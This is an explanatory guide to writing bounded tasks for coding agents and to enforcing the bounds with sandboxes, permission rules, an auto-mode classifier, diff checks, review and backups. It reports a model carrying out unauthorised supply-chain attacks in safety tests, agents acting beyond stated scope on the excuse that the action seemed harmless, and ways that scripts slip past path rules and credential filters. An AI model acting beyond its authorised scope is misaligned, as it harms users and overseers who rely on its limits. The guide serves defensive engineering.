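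The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had examined the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in 29.2% of runs of the institute's simulated cybersecurity tasks, GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply-chain attack that the task had not authorised. A supply-chain attack means tampering with software that others will install. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5 in a smaller set of tests.

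These rates don't apply to ordinary coding. The tasks were about hacking, OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. The institute's observations of individual runs are more relevant. The model sometimes continued after an explicit instruction that anything not listed was out of scope. In other runs, it concluded that an action was outside the permitted scope and took it anyway, arguing that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. Forbidding the action outright might remove the second excuse, but it would not have helped where the model knew the limit and considered the action harmless.

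## Writing a task with clear bounds

In the paired-prompt experiment, agents overreached less often when the prompt stated the task's scope. A developer who wants the same benefit has to decide what the prompt should say about scope.

### The parts of a bounded task

A bounded task answers seven questions before the agent starts.

| Part | Question it answers | Likely result if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
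| Outcome | What should be true at the end? | The agent chooses its own problem to solve |
| Starting point | Where should the agent read first? | Longer searches, or a repair to the first suspicious code it finds |
| Permitted changes | Which files and systems may it alter? | Edits to neighbouring code |
| Prohibited changes | What must stay as it is, even if changing it would help? | A working repair that causes damage elsewhere |
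| Check | Which test or command decides whether the work succeeded? | The agent relies on its own opinion |
| Stopping point | When should it finish? | Improvements nobody requested |
| Questions | Which discoveries should make it stop and ask? | A guess |

A list of permitted files can keep the agent from tidying a neighbouring module. The task also needs prohibitions, because the agent could break a rule such as "this function must keep returning text" while editing a permitted file.

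The check matters because an agent's decision to stop is weak evidence that it has succeeded. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every run, but only 44% of its runs passed an external check.

An agent should usually be allowed to read much more of the repository than it can edit. Suppose the developer lets the agent read and edit only the `billing` directory, hoping to protect everything else. The agent then finds only one caller of the date function, `billing/reminders.py`. It can't see that the monthly report and the tax module also call the function, so changing the function could break both, even though the agent didn't edit either one.

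Limits on reading are still useful when reading itself is risky, as with `.env` files, command history and customer records. Running a command should be treated like writing, since even a test script can change a database.

### The invoice ticket, written twice

Suppose the developer writes "Fix the date problems in billing." The plural suggests several problems, so the agent searches the whole directory for date handling. It finds the faulty leap-year check, and also two date formats and some hand-written parsing that Python's built-in parser could replace. Any of these could count as a date problem.

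The agent decides to use the built-in parser everywhere, which changes the function's return value from text to a date object. It updates `billing/reminders.py`, but the change also breaks the monthly report and the tax module, which are outside billing. The agent must either leave them broken or edit code that the request didn't mention. To test the result, it runs the import job, which bills real customers by default. The wording of the request gives some support to each of these choices.

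Here is the same work as a bounded task:

```
Invoices dated 29 February fail to import.

Outcome:    They import with the correct date. Other dates work as before.
Start at:   billing/import_job.py and the date function it calls.
Read:       Anything in the repository except .env files.
May change: billing/dates.py and the tests in tests/billing/.
Must not:   Change the type of value the date function returns.
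            Run the import without --sandbox.
            Re-import the failed invoices. The accounts team will do that.
Check:      Add a test for 29 February 2024 that fails before the repair.
            Then run pytest tests/billing.
Stop:       When those tests pass. List other date problems, but leave them.
Ask:        If the repair needs any other file, stop and report which and why.
```

The agent now has a reason to reject the built-in parser even if it never finds the other callers, because the parser would change the return type. It corrects the one operator, adds a test and runs the billing tests. It mentions the two date formats in its final message, so the developer can decide whether they justify another ticket.

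This ticket is much longer than the repair, and to write it the developer needs to know roughly where the fault is. A developer who doesn't know can first assign a task that permits reading and sandboxed tests but no edits, and that asks the agent for the cause and the files a repair would change. The developer can then use the agent's findings to write the "May change" line for the next task.

### When the right repair is outside the permitted files

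The developer may also have guessed wrong about which file needs the fix. Suppose `billing/dates.py` gets its leap-year check from `shared/calendar.py`, which the code for credit notes also uses. The correct fix is in the shared file, but the ticket doesn't allow the agent to edit it.

The agent could add a special case for 29 February to `billing/dates.py` without leaving its permitted files. Invoices would import and the tests would pass, but credit notes would still fail, and the next developer would have to work out why billing treats one day differently. All three agents in the Kubernetes comparison made a similar choice when they suppressed an error where it arose.

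The agent should instead leave the code alone and report the cause, the file that needs changing, the evidence and any other code that depends on it. The developer can then extend the agent's permission to the shared file or give the work to whoever maintains it.

A task whose only stopping rule is "stop when the tests pass" pushes the agent towards the workaround, because a report would leave the new test failing. The "Ask" line gives the agent another acceptable way to finish. The developer can make this more explicit by adding that such a report counts as completing the task.

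### Asking questions and planning before editing

Agents often don't ask when a request lacks information. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to shorten the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues, mainly by removing details such as code and error messages. They compared six models on the full issues, on the shortened issues, and on the shortened issues with an instruction to question a simulated user who had the full text.

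Every model solved significantly more of the shortened issues when it asked questions. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered the most, reaching 89% of its solve rate on the full issues, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54% of its own.

The researchers also made questions optional and varied how strongly the prompt encouraged them. When the prompt only mentioned that the agent could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the shortened issues. When the prompt described questions as critical to success, that fell to 18%, and the model asked unnecessary questions on only 3% of the full issues. Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions under any wording. With stronger encouragement, Llama asked questions on more than 90% of the full issues, so its questions were a poor indicator of whether an issue was missing information.

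These models are old, and the simulated user was probably more cooperative than a real one. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested somewhat newer models on incomplete office tasks, with 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2 asked its first question on average 43% of the way through its actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first 50% of the way through. By then, an agent working on the invoice ticket could have edited the date function or run the import.

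*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) measured how much 2026 models benefit from answers to their questions. Its 100 tasks are based on paid freelance jobs. In each, the agent had to build a new piece of software from an incomplete initial request. It could question a simulated client only before it began programming.

| Tasks passed | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements from the start |
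|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The benchmark overstates the effect for a project like the shop's, because the missing details included how to start the program and what its output should look like. An agent that didn't ask could easily fail the tests even if its software was otherwise sensible. In an existing repository, the agent can read much of this from the code. Still, both models did far better with complete requirements than with the chance to ask, so the developer has good reason to write down what she already knows.

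The best questions are about things the agent can't learn from the code. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that the Claude Sonnet models usually explored the repository first and then asked about expected behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 got nearly as much information from about four questions per issue as Qwen 3 Coder got from six. An agent working on the invoice ticket should find the callers itself, but it has to ask who will re-import the failed invoices.

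A plan gives the developer another chance to correct the agent before it edits anything. The plan can be as short as a list of the files to change, the reason for each change and the check to run. If the agent plans to "replace the date function with Python's parser", the developer can see the problem in one line instead of having to infer it from the code in a finished patch.

*SWE-Clar* offers indirect support for this. In a separate run, each model answered questions about 512 individual requirements, and the researchers compared the answers with test results from that model's code. Depending on the model, the code met the requirement 86% to 91% of the time when the answer was right and 34% to 68% of the time when it was wrong. A wrong answer is therefore a useful warning, but a right one doesn't guarantee correct code. Li and colleagues did not test whether reviewing a plan improves the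 result.

When nobody is available to approve an unattended agent's plan or answer its questions, the task needs a default for each likely uncertainty. If an action would be hard to undo, the default should be to skip it and report back.

### Splitting a long task

Suppose a task has ten steps, each with an independent 95% chance of success. The chance that all ten succeed is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

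Real steps aren't independent. If the agent misreads the ticket, it may get every step wrong. In an extreme case, a misreading ruins all ten steps in 5% of runs and every step succeeds in the other 95%, so each step still has a 95% success rate. A step's chance of success can also fall during a long session as the context window fills. If it falls evenly from 95% at the first step to 90% at the tenth, and the steps are otherwise independent, all ten succeed about 46% of the time.

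A check after each step can improve these odds. Suppose the agent retries a failed step once, again with a 95% chance of success. If the check catches every failure, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and all ten steps succeed 98% of the time. If it catches only 80% of failures, all ten succeed 89% of the time.

Retrying a step after a failed check doesn't help if the agent repeats its mistake, but the developer still learns where the work went wrong before later steps build on it. If the agent misreads the task and writes the check from the same misreading, the faulty step may pass. The developer can reduce that risk by specifying the expected result, such as "29 February 2024 imports as 2024-02-29".

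METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% horizon as the task length at which it should succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon as the shorter length at which it should succeed 80% of the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent runs.

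METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall steadily with the logarithm of task length. It can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h_{50})^k}$$

where $t$ is the task length, $h_{50}$ is the 50% horizon and $k$ sets how steeply success falls. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours and an 80% horizon of one hour, which makes $k$ two-thirds. The curve then predicts 91% success on 15-minute tasks and 20% on 64-hour tasks.

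METR's curve averages over different tasks, so its 80% success rate for one-hour tasks isn't the chance of success for each hour of a particular job. An agent may solve some one-hour tasks almost every time and others almost never. If a developer divided an eight-hour task into eight one-hour pieces, and each had an independent 80% chance, all eight would succeed only 17% of the time. The curve gives 50% for the undivided task because it doesn't assume that every hour of work carries the same independent risk.

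Splitting therefore helps because of the checks between pieces. With a perfect check and one independent retry, each piece would succeed 96% of the time, and all eight would succeed 72% of the time. If the agent can't do one of the pieces, retrying won't help, but the developer can do that piece herself.

By 2026, the strongest models had reached the limit of METR's original tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. METR could not produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

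The estimates also depend on how analysts process the data. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between people, could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

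In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Beyond that, difficulty rose steadily with task length. This suggests that splitting a half-hour task into three-minute pieces gains little, and that splitting a five-hour task into half-hour pieces could help more. However, the study compared separate tasks and did not split any.

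It is harder to tell whether the horizons apply to ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real tasks, which are messier than benchmark ones. In November 2026, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker on work that requires judgement. When models designed new evaluations, for example, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

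A developer therefore can't look up a horizon and use it as a maximum task size. Any such limit would also go out of date quickly, since the original plot showed the horizons doubling about every four months. The horizons do support asking for a check earlier when the work is long or hard to verify.

### What splitting costs

Each new piece of work usually starts with less context. For example, a second agent on a refunds ticket would have to rediscover that three modules expect text, unless the first agent recorded it in its notes.

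Splitting work into separate tasks can also hide a shared cause. Suppose the shop files separate tickets for failed invoices, failed credit notes and missing reminders, all caused by the same leap-year check in `shared/calendar.py`. Three agents with narrow permissions could each add a workaround to their own module, and each workaround would pass its tests while the shared fault remained. One read-only investigation of all three symptoms would be more likely to find the fault.

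Some work can't be divided by file. If the developer wants the shop to use date objects throughout, a first piece that changes only the date function breaks its callers until later pieces repair them. A better first piece adds a new function that returns date objects and keeps the old one. Later pieces switch callers to the new function one at a time, and the last piece removes the old function. The tests can pass after every piece, so the developer can stop after any of them with a working program.

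### Pull-request size and merging

Pull requests show how large agents' changes are, but not how clearly someone described the task. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, examined 31,268 closed agent pull requests. Projects merged 76.8% of them, compared with 82.8% of human ones. Each additional commit lowered the odds of merging by about 5%. Starting from the average, one more commit would lower the chance of merging to about 76%, and ten more to about 66%.

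Pham and Ghaleb advise maintainers to give agents narrow tasks, partly to avoid this drop. But the numbers of files and directories had no significant association with merging, and the number of commits is a poor measure of a pull request's size. One commit can contain thousands of lines, and a small pull request can gain several commits because a reviewer keeps finding faults.

Other studies link larger changes to lower merge rates more directly. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that unmerged pull requests tend to contain larger changes and touch more files. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis by Destefanis and colleagues in which larger changes were less likely to be merged for every agent. One reason may be conflicts with other work, since *AgenticFlict* (2026) reports more merge conflicts in larger pull requests.

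None of this shows that dividing a change would help it merge. Smaller requests may merge more often because they come from easier tasks or from people the project already trusts. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, projects merged 84% of documentation changes but only 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that attributes of the submitter were the dominant factor in the outcome across 40,214 pull requests. And if a developer divides one change into five pull requests, each with an independent 85% chance of merging, the chance that all five merge is only 44%.

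Whether a pull request was merged is also a weak measure of how well the agent did its task. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 353 rejected agent pull requests and found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons in the project's workflow, such as duplication or long inactivity, and the remaining 33.1% had no visible explanation. A better ticket might prevent some of the agent's failures, but it can't ensure that a busy maintainer will review the result.

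Small pull requests are easier to review. When a pull request changes only `billing/dates.py` and one test file, a reviewer can check it against the bounded ticket in a few minutes. If it also changes reminders, reports and tax, the reviewer has to decide whether each change belongs there.

### How much to specify

A task description can be too detailed, and stronger models may need less detail. As described earlier, Anthropic removed most of Claude Code's standing instructions for its newest models without a measurable loss on its coding evaluations. That is a reason to leave instructions about how to do the work out of a ticket. Telling the agent to read five files in a fixed order, for example, could prevent it from following a better lead.

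The starting point is probably the first part of a task description that a developer can leave out. In *Ambig-SWE*, Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the issues where it asked for and received file locations, and 38% of the others. For the newer Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 67% and 61%. The models chose when to ask, so the differences may not be due to the file locations alone. Still, the smaller gap for the newer model fits the idea that better models need less help finding code.

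Anthropic's result doesn't extend to limits on what the agent may do, because the evaluations did not measure overreach. A stronger model also can't work out every requirement for itself. In *SWE-Clar*, GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the tasks after asking its questions, fewer than the much weaker GPT-5.6 Luna passed with complete requirements. Even a very capable model couldn't learn from the shop's repository that the accounts team wants to re-import the failed invoices itself.

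## Enforcing the bounds and checking the result

The bounded invoice ticket prohibits running the import without `--sandbox`. This written limit works only if the model reads it correctly, still has it in the context window and follows it. An enforced limit doesn't depend on the model. If the harness blocks the command, or the machine has no password for the live system, the import can't bill anyone. According to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, instructions in a prompt or a CLAUDE.md file shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the harness allows.

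Every enforced limit has gaps, so developers combine several. This table lists them in the order of a run.

| Layer | Failure it stops | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only planning | Edits based on a misread ticket | Departures from the plan after approval |
| Separate branch or working copy | Damage to the developer's unfinished work | Damage to an outside database |
| Write access to named paths | Edits to `tax/` or `reports/` | A harmful edit in `billing/dates.py` |
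| No production credentials | A test run that bills real customers | Damage to whatever the test account can reach |
| Approval for irreversible actions | A deletion the developer recognises as wrong | A deletion she approves out of habit |
| Comparison of changed files with the ticket | Stray edits, whichever program made them | Extra edits in permitted files |
| Tests | Changes that break tested behaviour | Untested behaviour and unneeded code |
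| Human review | Poor design and unrequested changes | Actions that leave no trace in the diff |
| Backups the agent can't reach | Permanent loss of data | Payments and messages already sent |

### Planning in a separate copy

Barbaste and colleagues found a read-only planning mode in all four harnesses made by model developers: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe. In Claude Code's planning mode, the agent can read files and run commands to explore, but the harness normally blocks edits until the user approves a plan. Users seem to read these plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action.

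The block on edits during planning doesn't stop commands that aren't edits, such as running the import job, which can go ahead if a permission prompt or an automatic check allows it. Approving a plan also doesn't limit the agent to the files listed in the plan. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, approval switches the session to whichever mode the developer chooses. In auto mode, the agent can edit almost any file in the project, including ones the plan didn't mention.

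A Git worktree is a second working folder attached to the same repository. It keeps the agent's edits away from the developer's unfinished files, and she can delete it if the repair goes wrong. But both folders share one Git history, so deleting a branch from one removes it from the other. The import job in the second folder may also connect to the same live database as the original.

Folder links can lead out of the copy, as the junctions did when an agent deleted a developer's live files. Claude Code therefore checks both the path the agent requests and the file it leads to. An allow rule applies only if it matches both, while a deny rule applies if it matches either. These checks cover Claude Code's own file tools and the file commands it recognises, but not a script that opens or deletes files itself, like the one in the junction case.

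An operating-system sandbox restricts every process the agent starts, including scripts. If the live files are outside the sandbox's writable folders, a script that follows a link to them gets an error. Codex and Gemini CLI have sandboxes for Linux, macOS and Windows, and Claude Code has one that the user must turn on. Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider and OpenClaw have no built-in sandbox. Pi's developers argue that users could mistake a partial sandbox for a real security boundary. Sandboxes also take work to maintain, because the developer has to configure access for each new tool or service the agent needs.

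### Limiting paths and credentials

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that force a prompt, then allow rules, and the first match decides. The developer therefore can't deny every edit and then add an allow rule for one file. For the invoice ticket, she can use a mode called `dontAsk`, which refuses any action that would otherwise need her approval, and list the exceptions:

```
{
  "permissions": {
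    "allow": [
      "Edit(/billing/dates.py)",
      "Edit(/tests/billing/**)",
      "Bash(pytest tests/billing)",
      "Bash(python billing/import_job.py --sandbox)"
    ],
    "deny": ["Read(.env*)"]
  }
}
```

The agent can still read the other source files, so it can find the three callers. If the fault is in `shared/calendar.py`, the harness blocks the edit, and the ticket's "Ask" line requires the agent to report the fault.

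Other harnesses have different defaults. OpenCode allows everything inside the project but asks for approval before accessing paths outside it or reading `.env` files. Codex keeps `.git` and its own settings folders read-only even inside a writable folder.

Path rules don't check whether an edit is correct. The agent could break the three callers by switching to Python's date parser without editing anything outside `billing/dates.py`. The rules also don't control what a permitted command does. If the agent writes a billing test that calls the import job with its default settings, the harness will let it run the test because `pytest` is allowed, and the job will make the shop bill real customers.

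That mistake is harmless if the job has no password for the live system. The rule against reading `.env` files doesn't keep the password from the import job, which can open the file itself. Gemini CLI removes environment variables whose names contain words such as TOKEN, SECRET or KEY before each command, but such a filter can miss a password in a file. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read `.env` by default and send the credentials to the service they belong to. The shop should keep the live password off the machine and give the agent a test account and copies of the failed invoices. Blocking network access adds protection in case somebody leaves a live password behind.

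### Approval prompts and automatic approval

A harness can also ask the developer before taking an action she couldn't undo. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts, and the company's August 2026 post gives 97%. A high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful, although they also knew somebody was evaluating them.

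Anthropic ran the same commands through the classifier in auto mode, a second model that reviews actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The testers refused only six that it allowed, so counting their refusals too would have raised the total to 89.6%. A person who saw only a few prompts might do better, so the shop could reserve prompts for a handful of actions, such as running the import against the live system or deleting a branch. In Claude Code, a rule that forces a prompt also works in auto mode.

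The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the same information before deciding. Anthropic tested an earlier version, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed 17% |
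| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |

With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise overwriting the branch's history on the server. In later tests with Apollo Research, improvements to the classifier reduced its miss rate on artificial attacks from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this figure doesn't apply to ordinary use.

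Claude Code's requests to the classifier include the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and CLAUDE.md, but not the results of those calls. Leaving out the results prevents text in a file from misleading the classifier, but it removes useful information. The classifier can't infer from the command `python billing/import_job.py` alone that the job bills real customers, but a warning in CLAUDE.md or the ticket supplies that fact. The classifier also treats a limit stated in the conversation as a reason to block, but the limit can disappear when the harness compacts the session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule where the developer needs a guarantee.

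Auto mode doesn't address over-editing, because ordinary edits inside the working folder skip the classifier. It also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions unless the prompt explicitly relies on them, so the ticket's "Ask" line is still important.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. All these tests come from Anthropic, which sells the product, although outside firms ran parts of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommends an isolated environment, and the August post advises developers to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

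### Comparing the patch with the ticket

After the run, a short program can compare the changed files with the ticket's "May change" line:

```
base    = the commit where the work began
changed = git diff --name-only --no-renames base HEAD
allowed = billing/dates.py and everything in tests/billing/

fail if any changed file is not in allowed
fail if no file in tests/billing/ changed
```

The `--no-renames` option lists a moved file under both its old and new paths. The second condition detects when the test required by the ticket is missing. Because the program checks the committed result, it also finds edits that a script made outside the harness's file tools.

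The developer should run this check on a server where the agent can't edit the program or the list of allowed files. A failed check should also block the patch from merging. Jarmak points out that an advisory review can record a rejection while the work goes ahead.

The four-edit patch from the section on over-editing would pass, because all its edits were in `billing/dates.py`. The comparison also can't detect a database change or a file that Git ignores.

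Tests can catch some harmful edits inside permitted files. The server should confirm that the new leap-day test fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code, as the ticket requires. The agent can edit `tests/billing/`, so the server should also run the original versions of those tests in case the agent weakened one. The agent runs only the billing tests while it works, but the server can run the full suite, which takes 25 minutes. The full suite would reveal a changed return type if the reminders, reports or tax module has a test that uses the date function.

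### Human review under load

A reviewer can notice a needless helper or a poor design that passes every test, but agents increase the amount of code to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the number in early 2025. The study's main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by about 1.5, although developers chose when to start using it.

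The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while its pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Despite this, He and colleagues describe the rates of merges and reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) as stable, although the merge rate fell from 91% to 85%. Even a steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality when the review that decides what merges has become lighter.

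Reverts are better evidence because they happen after merging. If agents had suddenly begun to break the product much more often, developers would probably have reverted a larger share of the changes. That share fell slightly instead, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

An unchanged revert rate doesn't show that the code was as good as before. If developers revert the same share of 3.1 times as many pull requests, there are still 3.1 times as many reverts. Somebody also has to notice a fault before reverting the change, and people were reviewing a smaller share of the code. Developers are unlikely to revert a working repair because it contains an unneeded helper, and an unauthorised import run wouldn't appear in a pull request at all. He et al. acknowledge that counting reverts and follow-up fixes misses incidents, undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain.

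Reviewers at the company gave AI-written changes at least as much attention as other changes. After allowing for author, month and size, AI-written pull requests were about as likely as others to get a human review, drew about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. The decline in review therefore seems to come from the overall load. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 224 organisations with AI projects, where human comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of pull request. AI-assisted pull requests were less likely to get a review, typically by 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap.

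Figures from open-source projects look worse. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent pull requests in popular repositories. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. But maintainers can read a patch without leaving a comment, and a few very active projects can dominate such totals. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculated a separate rate for each project and found that the median project merged almost nothing without review.

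Comment counts are also hard to interpret. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than those from humans. Some of those comments may have come from other agents, since *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agent pull requests.

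Projects that do merge agents' changes without review seem to choose which ones by risk. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, they skipped review for 69% of agents' test changes, 41% of refactorings and 25% of bug fixes. Skipping review of the test changes would be a mistake for the shop, because it relies partly on the new test to judge whether the repair is correct.

He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may merge without human review. The shop could exempt spelling corrections in documentation but require review for changes to billing code. The reviewer of the leap-day repair should also get a list of the commands the agent ran, because the diff doesn't show them.

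### Backups the agent can't reach

Several harnesses can undo an agent's edits. OpenCode keeps a separate Git record of the files at each step, and Mistral Vibe can return to the state at an earlier user message. Pi can go back to an earlier point in the conversation but doesn't restore the files. If these records are on the same disk as the project, a script that deletes too much can delete them too.

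Jarmak's rule is to keep recovery data where the agent can't reach it. This depends on permissions as well as location. A backup in another building gives little protection if the agent can delete it using the password on its machine. The shop should push its repository to a remote server where the agent's account can't delete branches or overwrite history, and a different account should control the database backups.

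The developers also need to practise restoring the data, because a backup may be incomplete or depend on a password that was lost with the original machine. Restoring from a working nightly backup can still lose up to a day of invoices. If the agent has charged customers twice, restoring the database removes the record of the second charge but doesn't return the money. The shop would need the payment provider's records to find the affected customers and refund them.
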